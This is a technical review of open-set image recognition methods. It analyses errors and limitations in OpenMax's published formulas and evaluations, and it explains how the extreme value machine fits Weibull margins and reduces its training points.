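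Because OpenMax sums over $\alpha$ classes, it can reject an ordinary input. An ordinary cat should be far from the average dog, so the dog's logit can move to the unknown class even though nothing is wrong with the image. This rarely matters with three classes. But suppose $\alpha = 10$, the cat's logit is 10, and nine other classes have logits of 5. If the input lies exactly at the cat mean and far outside the other nine classes, the cat's logit stays at 10, but the unknown class gets 22.5, by far the highest score. This was presumably rare on ImageNet, where Bendale and Boult report only a modest loss of correct classifications. It could happen in a network where the runners-up have large positive logits and the classes form tight clusters.

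### An error in the published formula

The formulas above follow the text of the paper, but its pseudocode has a different one. Line 3 of Algorithm 2 in Bendale and Boult's preprint sets the factor that multiplies the $i$-th highest logit to

$$\omega_{s(i)}(x) = 1 - \frac{\alpha - i}{\alpha}\, \exp\left\{-\left(\frac{\lVert x-\tau_{s(i)}\rVert}{\lambda_{s(i)}}\right)^{\kappa_{s(i)}}\right\},$$

where $s(i)$ is the class with that logit. The conference version of Bendale and Boult's paper prints the same line.

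The exponential is the complement of the Weibull cumulative distribution function (CDF). It is 1 at distance zero and falls towards 0 far away, so this formula would take the most from inputs at the centre of a class and almost nothing from extreme outliers, which is the opposite of what the method is for. In the paper's text, the quantity is instead the Weibull CDF of the distance from the class mean, which rises with distance. The paper's proof includes the correct statement that the CDF increases with distance, but its conclusion that $1 - \omega$ decreases is true only of the misprinted formula.

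Some later papers repeat the error. Yoshihashi and colleagues correctly write the expression with the Weibull CDF, but then expand it as the same complement. Kareinen, Skyttä and colleagues (2025), in *Open-Set Plankton Recognition*, also call the term a CDF, but copy the printed formula and drop the minus sign in the exponent. Their exponential grows without limit, so it could remove more than the whole logit. These errors are probably in the write-up, not the code, because a classifier that rejected the most typical members of each class would be hard to miss. *Advanced Vision Transformers and Open-Set Learning for Robust Mosquito Classification* (2024) gives the CDF correctly, including the shift.

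The second problem with the printed line is the shift. The line subtracts $\tau$ from the input and leaves out the class mean. In Algorithm 1, $\tau_j$ shifts the distances before the fit. Bendale and Boult did the fitting with libMR, a software library for meta-recognition. According to its documentation, *LibMR, the MetaRecognition library*, the software keeps track of how it has translated and flipped the data, so users who compute probabilities with it need not handle the shift. Anyone who copies the scale and shape into another program must apply the shift separately. Suppose a class's tail begins at a distance of 30, and the fit to the amounts beyond 30 has a scale of 6 and a shape of 1.5. A typical member at distance 20 should get a probability of 0. Without the shift it gets 0.998, and OpenMax would reject nearly everything. Bendale and Boult also warn that libMR's fits differ slightly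 from those of other packages such as MATLAB.

The third problem is the rank weight. With $i$ running from 1 to $\alpha$, the printed weights for $\alpha = 3$ are 2/3, 1/3 and 0, so the top class can never lose its whole logit and the third class is never revised. With $\alpha = 1$, OpenMax would do nothing. Counting the ranks from 0, as many programming languages do, gives the weights 1, 2/3 and 1/3 used in the worked example. With the printed weights and the correct CDF, the fox's probability of being unknown in that example is 0.10 instead of 0.94, and OpenMax accepts it as a cat. The difference shrinks as $\alpha$ grows. If the network had seven more classes with logits of zero and $\alpha$ were 10, the probability would be 0.92 with the printed weights and 0.98 with ranks counted from 0.

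### Negative logits

The multiplication in OpenMax lowers a class's score only if its logit is positive. A weight of 0.4 reduces a logit of 4 to 1.6, but it raises a logit of −4 to −1.6, which makes the class more likely. OpenMax then adds the amount removed, −2.4, to the unknown logit, which lowers it. An input far from a class with a negative logit thus gets a higher score for that class and a lower score for "unknown".

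The bicycle picture from the first section, with logits of 2 for cat, −1 for dog and −2 for horse, shows how large the effect can be. Suppose the picture is so far from all three means that every Weibull probability is 1, the strongest possible evidence that it is unknown. The table shows the result for these logits and for two other networks, one whose logits are all 3 higher and one whose logits are all 3 lower.

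| Logits for cat, dog, horse | Softmax, cat | OpenMax, cat | OpenMax, unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 2, 1 | 0.94 | 0.001 | 0.99 |
| 2, −1, −2 | 0.94 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| −1, −4, −5 | 0.94 | 0.77 | 0.004 |

The three networks are the same classifier, since adding a constant to every logit doesn't change the softmax output. The constant also shifts the class means and the images' logits equally, so the Euclidean distances and Weibull fits don't change. Yet OpenMax firmly rejects the bicycle in the first network and accepts it as a cat in the third.

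The usual training loss depends only on the softmax probabilities, so it is the same for all of these networks. In practice, the constant depends on how training starts. The gradients of the loss with respect to the logits add up to zero across classes, so plain gradient descent leaves the sum of the last layer's weight vectors at its starting value, which is usually close to zero. The logits of an image then also add up to about zero, so some of them must be negative.

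This is less of a problem with 1,000 classes and $\alpha = 10$, because the ten highest logits will usually be positive. It matters more on the small benchmarks common in open-set research. The pytorch-ood library sets $\alpha$ to 10 by default (*Source code for pytorch_ood.detector.openmax.torch*), which includes every class on a ten-class network. One could add a constant to make all logits positive, but the table shows that its size would affect how much OpenMax rejects, so it would become another setting to tune.

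### Logits or deep features

Later papers differ on which vector OpenMax uses to measure distances. Bendale and Boult say they use the "penultimate layer", by which they mean AlexNet's FC8 layer, which has one value per class. They count softmax as a layer of its own, so FC8 is second to last. The documentation for their code confirms that the means are averages of FC8, although the saved files also include FC7, the layer before it. Most readers today would take "penultimate layer" to mean the deep features, which are the input to the last layer with weights.

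pytorch-ood follows the original and places its class centres among the logits. Bisgin, Palechor and colleagues (2024), in *Large-Scale Evaluation of Open-Set Image Classification Techniques*, instead describe the original activation vectors as deep features. Their version measures distances between features but still uses the result to revise the logits. It also replaces the original distance with the cosine distance, which depends only on the angle between two vectors, and multiplies it by an adjustable factor to make the class models more compact. Because the scale of a Weibull fit grows in proportion to the data, this factor can have an effect only if it is applied to the training distances and not to those of new inputs.

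The two choices can give quite different distances. The logits are $W\Phi(x)$ plus a constant, where $\Phi(x)$ is the feature vector and the rows of $W$ are the class weights. If $\bar\Phi_j$ is the average feature vector of the examples that define $\mu_j$, the constant cancels and the distance between logits is

$$d_j = \lVert W\,(\Phi(x) - \bar\Phi_j) \rVert.$$

Differences between features that $W$ maps to zero do not appear in the logits. In a network with 512 features and 10 classes, there are at least 502 independent directions in which the features can change without affecting the logits. If an unknown input differs from the average cat only in these directions, its logits are at the centre of the cat class, although its features may be far outside it. But known cats may also vary a lot in these directions, which adds noise to the feature distances. The argument about patterns of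 related classes applies directly only to logits, because an individual feature does not represent a class.

Neither choice guarantees that known inputs will be close to their class mean. Miller, Sünderhauf and colleagues (2021), in *Class Anchor Clustering*, point out that distance-based methods assume the logits form tight clusters, which standard training does not ensure. Yoshihashi and colleagues object that logits are trained to separate the classes and need not preserve the information needed to judge whether an input plausibly belongs to one. An OpenMax result is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which vector and distance were used.

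### Does OpenMax bound the region labelled as known?

Bendale and Boult claim that OpenMax has a theoretical advantage over a softmax threshold because it accepts inputs only in a bounded region around the training data. The claim relies on open space risk, which Mahdavi and Carvalho define for each class as a ratio of two integrals of a function that is positive wherever the classifier assigns the class. The numerator covers only open space, the part far from any training example of the class, while the denominator also covers the training examples. The ratio is the share of the labelled region that is far from the class's training examples. A softmax threshold does not bound that region. If the cat logit rises from 10 to 10,000 while the other logits stay the same, the input moves farther from all real cats, but its softmax probability of being a cat gets closer to 1.

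OpenMax handles this case well because the distance from the cat mean grows with the cat logit, and the Weibull probability approaches 1 so quickly that the revised cat logit goes to zero. The unknown class then receives the entire logit and has the highest score. Bendale and Boult generalize this in a proof. They argue that the Weibull CDF rises with distance and that OpenMax is a monotonic transformation of it, then apply theorems from earlier work.

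With negative logits, however, the transformation is not monotonic, and the claim fails for the formulas as they stand. Multiplying the logits in the last row of the bicycle table by ten gives −10, −40 and −50. This moves the input much farther from every mean, but raises its probability of being a cat from 0.77 to practically 1. Scaling the logits further makes the acceptance even more confident, so the threshold $\epsilon$ does not reject the input. The argument works if the $\alpha$ highest logits are all positive, but the theorem does not state this condition. Real networks may never produce logits like those in the example, but the theorem is supposed to cover the whole activation space.

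Where the bound holds, it comes from the Euclidean distance, and extreme value theory contributes little. Rejecting every input more than a fixed distance from the nearest class mean would also bound the accepted region, without a Weibull fit.

The bound also applies to activation vectors, not images. Bendale and Boult measure open space among the activations because distances between pixels are a poor guide to what a picture shows. But a network can map any number of unfamiliar images to points close to a class mean, and OpenMax will accept these images. Bendale and Boult acknowledge that OpenMax is unlikely to reject unknown classes that are fine-grained variants of known ones.

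The choice of distance matters for the same reason. Bendale and Boult note in their supplement that cosine distance does not bound the accepted region. An activation vector pointing in the same direction as the class mean has a cosine distance of zero however long it is, so the accepted region is a cone that extends to infinity. Their experiments used a weighted combination of Euclidean and cosine distance, which did slightly better than either alone. The version that Bisgin and colleagues tested uses only cosine distance, so the original argument for a bounded region does not apply to it.

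## OpenMax against a softmax threshold in its first tests

Bendale and Boult tested OpenMax on a pretrained AlexNet, which knew the 1,000 classes of the 2012 ImageNet competition. Their test set had 80,000 images of three kinds:

- 50,000 validation images from the known classes
- 15,000 photographs from about 360 classes that were in the 2010 competition but not the 2012 one
- 15,000 fooling images, 15 for each known class, which other researchers had generated with an evolutionary algorithm or by adjusting pixels to raise one class's score

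OpenMax correctly classified 3,450 more images (4.3% of the test set) than a softmax threshold at its best cut-off, and 9,847 more (12.3%) than the plain network, which rejects nothing.

These gains must consist mostly of correct rejections, because OpenMax does little to correct wrong labels. AlexNet labels about 57% of the validation images correctly, which is some 28,550 images, or 36% of the whole test set. Adding the reported gains brings overall accuracy to roughly 44% for the softmax threshold and 48% for OpenMax. Rejecting every image would give an accuracy of 37.5%. OpenMax therefore did best, but it still got about half the images wrong.

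### An unusual F-measure

Bendale and Boult used the F-measure to compare the methods across cut-offs. They counted a known image with the correct label as a true positive, a known image with the wrong label as a false positive, and an accepted unknown image as a false negative. Most people would call an accepted unknown image a false positive. The choice of name is harmless, because the F-measure treats both kinds of error alike:

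$$F = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN}$$

More importantly, the definition does not make clear whether a known image that the system rejects counts as an "incorrect classification" or is left out. If it is left out, the F-measure can rise even when the system detects no unknown images. Suppose a network labels six of ten known images correctly and accepts all six unknown ones. Its F-measure is 12/22, or 0.545. A threshold that rejects two of the mislabelled images and one correctly labelled image raises this to 10/18, or 0.556, although the network still accepts all six unknown images.

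Bendale and Boult observed that OpenMax often rejected known images that the network had misclassified, especially pictures with several objects. One picture with the official label "agama", a kind of lizard, also showed a jeep. OpenMax rejected the full picture but accepted separate crops of the lizard and the jeep. Rejecting misclassified known images is useful, but it is different from detecting unknown classes, and a softmax threshold can also benefit from it.

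### Fooling images and real unknown classes

Half of the unknown images in the test were fooling images, which are designed to be hard for a softmax threshold to reject. OpenMax's distances are meant to catch such images.

Bendale and Boult did not break down the 3,450 additional images by kind of unknown. The whole gain could have come from fooling images, since the total would be the same if OpenMax had rejected an additional 23% of the 15,000 fooling images and matched the softmax threshold on everything else.

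Bendale and Boult plotted rejection rates separately for the two kinds of input, and OpenMax rejected more of both. But the plots compare the methods at the same numerical cut-off, which favours OpenMax. Its extra class takes probability away from the known ones, so at a given cut-off it rejects more inputs of every kind, as Bendale and Boult point out. A softmax threshold with a higher cut-off would also reject more unknown images. A fair comparison on real unknown classes requires the rejection rates when both methods wrongly reject the same number of known images, which the separate plots do not show.

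Bendale and Boult write in the paper's supplement that "fooling rejection is much stronger than open set rejection", and they attribute the difference to unknown classes that resemble known ones. One example is the subway train that OpenMax accepted as a streetcar. Some of the dropped 2010 classes were close relatives of 2012 classes, while others only looked similar. When Bendale and Boult mapped the distances between the class means, they found that most of OpenMax's errors involved such fine-grained distinctions.

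Closely related classes also cause errors on images from known classes. Softmax correctly labelled one validation photograph as a police van, with a probability of 0.65, but OpenMax labelled it as an ambulance, with a probability of 0.45. When OpenMax lowers the logit of the top class, the runner-up can overtake it, so OpenMax can introduce wrong labels as well as wrong rejections.

Bendale and Boult left out adversarial images, which are ordinary photographs with tiny changes that make a network mislabel them. OpenMax rejected a photograph of a hammerhead shark altered so that the network would label it a scuba diver, and after a slight blur it accepted the picture as a hammerhead. Bendale and Boult expected OpenMax to fail if an image were altered to resemble a similar class, such as another shark, so the overall result would have depended mainly on which pairs of classes they chose.

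### The missing baselines

Bendale and Boult compared OpenMax with a softmax threshold, but not with the maximum logit score or a plain threshold on the distance to the class mean. They argued that one distance threshold would not suit every class, but did not test this.

Without these baselines, it is hard to say why OpenMax did better. The gain could have come from using logits before softmax compresses them, measuring distances to class means, or converting those distances with Weibull curves. Even if classes need separate scales, one could divide each distance by the average distance for its class, without extreme value theory. A test of the Weibull fit would have to compare it with a simpler method like this.

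The only other open-set method in the paper was the 1-vs-set machine, a linear classifier with a rejection rule. Bendale and Boult trained it on AlexNet's logits, and its F-measure was 0.407, against 0.595 for OpenMax. It was a weak baseline, since by the paper's definitions the plain network would score above 0.5 without rejecting anything.

### Varying α and the distance measure

OpenMax had several settings to tune, while the softmax threshold had only its cut-off. Tail size, which a later section covers, had the clearest trade-off between catching unknown images and wrongly rejecting known ones. The supplement reports results for three distance measures and for different values of $\alpha$, the number of top classes that OpenMax revises.

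With the tail size fixed at 20, the F-measure was higher at the chosen $\alpha = 10$ than at $\alpha = 5$. The sixth to tenth classes may carry useful information, but the improvement could also come from the rank weights. These fall more slowly when $\alpha$ is larger, so OpenMax revises the second class more strongly. If ranks count from zero, that class's weight is 0.8 with $\alpha = 5$ and 0.9 with $\alpha = 10$. Testing which explanation is right would require varying the number of classes and the weights separately.

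OpenMax beat the softmax threshold with Euclidean distance, cosine distance and the weighted combination, and the differences between the three were marginal. Because OpenMax did about as well with cosine distance, which leaves the accepted region unbounded, bounding that region probably wasn't the main reason for its advantage on these images.

### The small-image benchmarks

*Open Set Learning with Counterfactual Images* (Neal, Olson and colleagues, 2018) compared OpenMax with a softmax threshold on much smaller images. Both used the same trained network and served as baselines for the paper's own method, which trained an additional "unknown" class on artificial images generated near the known classes.

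Three of the benchmarks randomly divided the ten classes of a data set into six known and four unknown classes. The data sets were MNIST (handwritten digits), SVHN (house numbers from street photographs) and CIFAR-10 (animals and vehicles). Two other benchmarks, CIFAR+10 and CIFAR+50, used four vehicle classes from CIFAR-10 as known and 10 or 50 animal classes from the related CIFAR-100 as unknown. The sixth benchmark was TinyImageNet. All results were averages over five random choices of classes.

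The table gives the AUROCs. Its last two columns come from Vaze and colleagues, who later trained a network of the same design for 600 passes through the data, with more varied training images and a better learning-rate schedule.

| Benchmark | Softmax (2018) | OpenMax (2018) | Softmax, better training | Maximum logit, better training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.978 | 0.981 | 0.986 | 0.993 |
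| SVHN | 0.886 | 0.894 | 0.960 | 0.971 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.677 | 0.695 | 0.901 | 0.936 |
| CIFAR+10 | 0.816 | 0.817 | 0.956 | 0.979 |
| CIFAR+50 | 0.805 | 0.796 | 0.940 | 0.965 |
| TinyImageNet | 0.577 | 0.576 | 0.827 | 0.830 |

In the 2018 comparison, OpenMax did better than the softmax threshold on four benchmarks and worse on two, with an average advantage of 0.003. Its largest gain, 0.018 on CIFAR-10, was less than half the standard deviation across the five class choices, which was about 0.04. Both methods were tested on the same choices, so a small gain could still have been consistent across them, but Neal and colleagues did not report the differences for individual choices.

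OpenMax also benefited from tuning. Neal and colleagues chose its tail size of 20 by searching for the highest AUROC, which requires examples of unknown inputs to compute. The softmax threshold has nothing to tune for AUROC.

They also replaced the rank weights with a constant 1, because they found the weights unnecessary with fewer than 1,000 classes. OpenMax then revises every class, including those with negative logits. Suppose an input is so far from all six known classes that every Weibull probability is 1. All six revised logits are then zero, and the unknown class's logit is the sum of the original logits. If that sum is also about zero, as it tends to be after training with plain gradient descent, all seven classes get a probability of about 1/7. That is still much more than the unknown class would get for a typical known input, so the AUROC would not necessarily fall. But the unknown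 class does not clearly have the highest probability, so a working system would have to rely on the threshold for low probabilities to reject the input.

Better training helps far more than OpenMax does. On CIFAR-10, it raised the softmax threshold's AUROC by 0.224, about twelve times OpenMax's gain. Vaze and colleagues found a correlation of 0.95 between accuracy on known classes and AUROC across the benchmarks. The maximum logit score, which the early OpenMax tests left out, then beat the softmax threshold on all six benchmarks.

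They also doubted that these benchmarks measure whether a network can recognize new classes. A network trained only on airplanes, cars, ships and trucks has little basis for learning what counts as a class, so it may reject an animal because of low-level differences between the images.

### Later checks on small images

Vaze and colleagues did not fit OpenMax to their better networks, so their results alone cannot support the claim in *COSTARR* (2025), a paper on a later rejection method, that OpenMax did not do much better than a good ordinary classifier. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2022) compared the methods more directly in *OpenOOD*, running all three in one codebase. They used a small network for MNIST and ResNet-18, a standard 18-layer network, for the other data sets. They trained the networks for 100 passes over the training data and tried up to five values for each method's settings.

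| Benchmark (known/unknown classes) | Softmax | Maximum logit | OpenMax |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (6/4) | 0.962 | 0.980 | 0.973 |
| CIFAR-10 (6/4) | 0.853 | 0.848 | 0.842 |
| CIFAR-100 (50/50) | 0.810 | 0.827 | 0.709 |
| TinyImageNet (20/180) | 0.730 | 0.755 | 0.701 |

OpenMax beat the softmax threshold only on MNIST and trailed the maximum logit score on every dataset. Yang and colleagues ran each method with only one random seed, so the differences of about 0.01 on CIFAR-10 could easily be due to chance. The deficit of 0.10 on CIFAR-100 is harder to attribute to chance, although poorly chosen settings could have contributed.

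AUROC also does not measure the errors OpenMax can introduce into the labels of known inputs. Neal and colleagues reported identical accuracy on known classes for OpenMax and softmax, but they measured it with the detection of unknowns switched off. *Circumventing Magnitude Collapse via Modular Two-Stage Open-Set Recognition* (van den Bergh, Bisgin and colleagues, 2026) compares five rejection methods and notes that all except OpenMax simply keep the class with the largest logit. Yang and colleagues tested networks trained on all 100 classes of CIFAR-100 and found an accuracy of 77.1% for softmax and 56.1% for OpenMax. Either rejecting known images or changing their labels could cause such a loss.

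OpenMax did better in another study, which used a measure that counts both labels and rejections. In *Evaluating Uncertainty Calibration for Open-Set Recognition*, Lyu, Gutierrez and Beksi (2022) trained networks on six classes of CIFAR-10 or SVHN and tested them on all ten. With a ResNet, OpenMax raised accuracy from 60.3% to 63.2% on CIFAR-10 and from 79.3% to 81.1% on SVHN. With DenseNet, another standard design, the gains were 2.1 and 0.6 percentage points. However, accuracy depends on the cut-off, and Lyu and colleagues do not explain how they chose it, so a better softmax threshold might have removed gains of this size.

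The tests also measured how closely the probabilities matched how often the systems were right. On CIFAR-10 with the ResNet, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 0.346 for the softmax threshold and 0.335 for OpenMax. The Brier score, which averages the squared errors of the probabilities, was slightly worse for OpenMax, at 0.841 against 0.814. Rescaling the logits with a constant fitted on held-out data improved both methods, but the gap for OpenMax was still 0.197.

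## The extreme value machine

OpenMax uses a class's own outliers to estimate how far the class extends. Another approach is to use the distance to neighbouring classes. The farther a particular cat is from the nearest dogs, the more room there is around it for unseen cats. Rudd, Jain and colleagues built a classifier on this idea in *The Extreme Value Machine* (2015) and published a revised version in 2018.

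The extreme value machine (EVM) needs only labelled vectors and a distance between them. The vectors can be deep features from a neural network, in which case the EVM replaces the last layer and uses neither logits nor softmax.

The central quantity in the extreme value machine is the margin, the gap between a decision boundary and the nearest training examples. Support vector machines are classifiers that put the boundary where this gap is widest. For a class with a single training example, the boundary is halfway between that example and the closest example of any other class. Which example is closest depends partly on chance in sampling, so another training set would give a different margin. Rudd and colleagues therefore estimate a distribution of margins from several of the nearest examples.

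### A curve for every training point

For each training point $x_i$, the EVM does the following:

1. Find the $\tau$ training points from other classes that are closest to $x_i$.
2. Halve their distances to $x_i$. The half-distance $m_{ij} = \lVert x_i - x_j\rVert/2$ is the margin that $x_i$ would have if $x_j$ were its closest neighbour from another class.
3. Fit a Weibull distribution to the $\tau$ half-distances, and store its scale $\lambda_i$ and shape $\kappa_i$.

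The probability that a new point $x$ belongs with $x_i$ is then the fitted probability that the margin is larger than the distance between them:

$$\Psi_i(x) = \exp\left\{-\left(\frac{\lVert x - x_i\rVert}{\lambda_i}\right)^{\kappa_i}\right\}$$

This is the complement of the Weibull CDF, which is correct here because membership should decrease with distance. The same expression appears in OpenMax's pseudocode by mistake.

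The table gives $\Psi$ at three distances for a scale of 2 and three different shapes.

| Shape | $d = 1$ | $d = 2$ | $d = 3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.61 | 0.37 | 0.22 |
| 4 | 0.94 | 0.37 | 0.006 |
| 20 | 1.00 | 0.37 | 0.00 |

With a shape of 4, a new point at distance 3 from $x_i$ gets almost no probability, although it is closer to $x_i$ than about 73% of the neighbours that the fitted curve describes. The probability depends on half the distance to each neighbour, and 3 is greater than nearly all of these half-distances.

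When the $\tau$ neighbours are all at similar distances, the shape is large and the curve has a flat top and a steep edge. Shapes of 1 and 2 give the exponential and Gaussian curves that many SVMs use. Rudd and colleagues fixed the shape at each of these values on a data set of letters, and the EVM became very poor at open-set recognition. The fitted shapes varied widely and were often above 2. A larger fixed shape might have done better, so the experiment doesn't show that each point needs its own fit. In image matching, by contrast, Fragoso and Turk had improved on the Weibull by fixing the shape at 2.

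### How it differs from OpenMax

OpenMax fits one curve per class, using the class's own outliers, while the EVM fits one per training point, using members of other classes. If a class forms two separate clusters, its mean may fall in the empty space between them, which is a problem for OpenMax because it measures distance from the mean. The EVM has curves around the points in both clusters and leaves the gap between them uncovered.

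The EVM also handles rare classes more easily than OpenMax. OpenMax needs a tail of perhaps 20 examples from each class, but the EVM takes its tail from all the other classes, so it can fit a curve for a class with one example. Koch, Liebezeit and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring the Open World Using Incremental Extreme Value Machines*, see this as the reason it works well with classes of very different sizes.

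The EVM needs training examples from at least two classes, so Vignotto and Engelke could not run it on a medical data set in which every known example was a healthy patient. The boundary of a class also depends on which other classes are in the training set, and they object that this makes the boundary too loose for a known class that lies far from the rest.

### The margin theorem

Rudd and colleagues justify the Weibull with a theorem about a fixed training point $x_i$. Under the theorem, the smallest half-distance follows a Weibull distribution if there are enough points from other classes, those points come from "well behaved" distributions, and the margin has a continuous, non-degenerate limit distribution.

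The proof applies the Fisher–Tippett–Gnedenko theorem to the negated half-distances. Because these cannot exceed zero, the proof takes the limit to be the reversed Weibull, the only one of the three limit types with an upper bound. Changing the sign back gives the ordinary Weibull.

Bounded data can also have a Gumbel limit, the case that *Estimation of the finite right endpoint in the Gumbel domain* (2013) covers, so boundedness alone does not justify choosing the reversed Weibull. The proof also needs the probability of very small distances to shrink like a power of the distance. This holds, for example, if the other classes have a positive, continuous density at $x_i$.

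Vignotto and Engelke object that the formula for $\Psi$ sets the lower bound of the margins at zero, which assumes that no two classes are perfectly separated. When classes are separated, a Weibull distribution that starts at zero can only approximate the gap between them with a larger shape parameter.

They also object that the $\tau$ smallest values of one sample require a GPD, as in meta-recognition and OpenMax. The mismatch affects what $\Psi$ means, because the theorem is about the single smallest half-distance, while the curve describes all $\tau$ of them. With a scale of 2 and a shape of 4, $\Psi$ is 0.94 at distance 1. If 20 half-distances were independent draws from this curve, the probability that even the smallest exceeded 1 would be $0.94^{20}$, or about 0.29. So 0.94 is closer to the share of nearby points from other classes whose halfway mark lies beyond the new point, not the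 probability that the margin is larger than 1.

That share may be the more useful number. A boundary that depended only on the closest neighbour would shift whenever that neighbour had a wrong label. Rudd and colleagues point out that the Weibull fit prevents a few mislabelled points from setting the boundary, and that a larger $\tau$ makes the boundary softer. This is a sensible reason to use several neighbours, but it does not depend on a limit theorem.

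### From points to classes

The score of a class is the largest $\Psi$ among its training points:

$$\hat P(y \mid x) = \max_{i:\, y_i = y} \Psi_i(x)$$

The EVM assigns the input to the class with the highest score if that score is at least a threshold $\delta$, and otherwise labels the input as unknown. Rudd and colleagues also allow averaging the $k$ largest values in each class. The class scores need not add up to one, so unlike softmax probabilities, they can all be close to zero.

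The EVM can choose a class other than that of the nearest training point. Suppose a new input is 1.5 units from the nearest dog and 2.2 units from the nearest cat. The dog is in a crowded region, and its curve has a scale of 1 and a shape of 4. The cat is in a less crowded region, and its curve has a scale of 2 and the same shape. If no other training point is near, the scores are 0.006 for dog and 0.23 for cat, so the EVM either labels the input as a cat or rejects it, depending on $\delta$.

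To set $\delta$ in their tests, Rudd and colleagues used half the "openness", a measure from earlier work on open-set recognition. With $K$ known classes and $T$ classes in the test, it is

$$1 - \sqrt{\frac{2K}{K+T}}.$$

For 15 known letters and a test on all 26, the openness is 0.145 and the threshold is 0.07. With this threshold, the EVM would accept the input above as a cat. The formula requires the number of unknown classes in the test, which would not be available in deployment. Vignotto and Engelke criticize the heuristic because it doesn't control the share of known inputs that the EVM wrongly rejects. One could fix this by choosing $\delta$ on held-out known examples, as with any other score.

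Thresholding $\Psi_i$ at $\delta$ is the same as accepting everything within a fixed radius of $x_i$:

$$\lVert x - x_i\rVert \le \lambda_i\,(-\ln\delta)^{1/\kappa_i}$$

With a scale of 2 and a shape of 4, the radius is 1.8 for $\delta = 0.5$ and 2.5 for $\delta = 0.07$. The accepted region is therefore a finite collection of balls around training points, so it is bounded for any positive $\delta$. This guarantee does not depend on the signs of the logits, unlike OpenMax's.

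Rudd and colleagues' proof relies on a theorem from Bendale and Boult's *Towards Open World Recognition* (2014) about thresholding scores that fall with distance from the training data. A bounded region can still be far too large or too small, and Bendale and Boult add that a threshold strict enough to remove all open space risk may leave little or no ability to recognize new examples of the known classes.

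### Keeping only the extreme vectors

An EVM that stored every training point would be slow and need a lot of memory. Many points are redundant, because a typical cat lies inside the balls of several other cats. Rudd and colleagues say that $x_i$ covers another member of its class, $x_j$, if $\Psi_i(x_j)$ is at least a threshold $\varsigma$, which they set to 0.5. They look for the smallest set of points that covers the whole class, and call these points extreme vectors.

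Finding the smallest set is an instance of Set Cover, a problem with no known efficient exact solution. A greedy approximation repeatedly picks the point that covers the most uncovered members of the class, until all of them are covered. For a class with $N$ points, the resulting set is at most about $1 + \ln N$ times as large as the smallest possible one.

For example, five cats might lie at positions 0, 1, 2, 3 and 6 on a line, each with a scale of 2 and a shape of 4. Each cat covers everything within 1.8 units. The greedy method could start with the cat at 1, which covers the cats at 0, 1 and 2. It then needs one point to cover the cat at 3 and another to cover the cat at 6, which no other cat covers, so it keeps three of the five.

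Reduction shrinks the accepted region, because discarding a point also removes its ball. If $\delta$ is at most $\varsigma$, reduction never makes the EVM reject a training point, since every discarded point still gets a score of at least $\varsigma$ from an extreme vector. A larger $\tau$ usually leaves fewer extreme vectors, because wider curves cover more points.

The greedy method must cover every point, so an outlier such as the isolated cat at position 6 always becomes an extreme vector, even if it is a mislabelled dog. The 2015 version had an optional step that removed such points if another class covered them. Koch and colleagues found that the original reduction is sensitive to outliers and produces scattered decision boundaries, especially with a limit on the number of extreme vectors. Their alternative keeps a fixed number of points per class and favours those with the highest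 total $\Psi$ over the other members of the class. These points tend to lie near the centres of dense regions.

### Adding classes

The EVM can learn a new class without retraining the network, provided that the features also suit the new class. Each new example needs its own curve, fitted against the existing classes. An old point's curve also changes if a new example is among its $\tau$ nearest neighbours from other classes.

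Refitting every curve after each addition is slow and mostly unnecessary. Koch and colleagues also store the distance from each extreme vector to the farthest of its $\tau$ neighbours. If a new example is farther away than that, the tail and the curve stay the same. The result is identical to refitting everything, as long as the EVM has not discarded any points.

How much refitting the shortcut avoids depends on the tail size $\tau$ and the batch size. On a subset of MNIST, 0.56% of the curves needed refitting with a tail size of 5 and batches of 5 images, 33% with a tail size of 100 and batches of 25, and 99.5% when both were 250. On a collection of face photographs with few images per person, the shortcut made training 28 times faster on average.

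### Results on letters and objects

Rudd and colleagues first tested the EVM on features that did not come from a neural network, comparing it with the W-SVM, which combines two SVMs and calibrates their scores with Weibull curves. The letter data set has 20,000 examples of the 26 letters, each described by 16 measurements. For MNIST, they used the pixels of the digit images. For ALOI, a collection of photographs of 1,000 objects, they used 128 features per image.

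The table shows the results of the 2015 version when all test classes were known, with the number of stored vectors in brackets. The EVM used its default settings throughout.

| Data set | EVM | W-SVM, default settings | W-SVM, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letters | 95.3% (6,031) | 75.3% (40,549) | 97.0% (26,899) |
| MNIST | 94.5% (46,157) | 92.8% (81,975) | 98.1% (69,081) |
| ALOI | 94.8% (25,598) | 76.2% (262,730) | too slow to tune |

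The EVM did much better than an untuned W-SVM on letters and objects, but worse than a tuned one in every available comparison. On MNIST, a tuned ordinary SVM was smaller and more accurate than the EVM, reaching 98.7% with 37,540 vectors. Rudd and colleagues suspected that the EVM's soft margin handles dense, overlapping classes poorly, but did not test this.

The counts also make the saving in memory look larger than it is. The W-SVM's 40,549 vectors are about twice the number of examples in the letter data set, so the count must include many examples more than once. An implementation could store each example once and share it between the classes. The EVM was still much faster on ALOI, classifying the test images in 479 seconds compared with 9,396 for the W-SVM.

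For the open-set test on letters, Rudd and colleagues chose 15 letters at random as known classes, gradually added the other 11 to the test, and repeated this 20 times. In the 2015 version of the paper, the EVM clearly outperformed the W-SVM. In the published version, the two were roughly equal, although the EVM stored far fewer points. The earlier algorithm chose a separate tail size for each training point, while the published one uses a single $\tau$.

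The 2015 comparison also used the same threshold, half the openness, for all methods. A score of 0.07 can mean different things for an EVM and an SVM, so this threshold may be close to the best one for one method and far from it for another. A comparison by AUROC would have avoided this problem.

In the open-set test on ALOI, the EVM was more accurate than the W-SVM until the W-SVM overtook it as unknown classes came to make up a large share of the test. Rudd and colleagues explain that the W-SVM tends to reject many inputs. With 75% unknown classes, even a system that rejected everything would be 75% accurate.

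### ImageNet with AlexNet features

The test on deep features compared the EVM with the nearest non-outlier method (NNO), which Bendale and Boult introduced in *Towards Open World Recognition*. NNO represents each class by its mean and measures distances after a linear transformation that it learns from the first classes. It assigns an input to the class with the nearest mean, unless the input is farther than a fixed radius from every mean. The radius is the same for all classes. To add a class, NNO computes only one more mean.

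Bendale and Boult's protocol starts with 50 ImageNet classes and adds 50 at a time until there are 200 known classes. At each stage, the test includes images from 100, 200 or 500 unknown classes. Their experiments used features built from SIFT descriptors. Rudd and colleagues adapted the protocol to deep features from AlexNet, and the EVM significantly outperformed NNO in both accuracy and F-measure.

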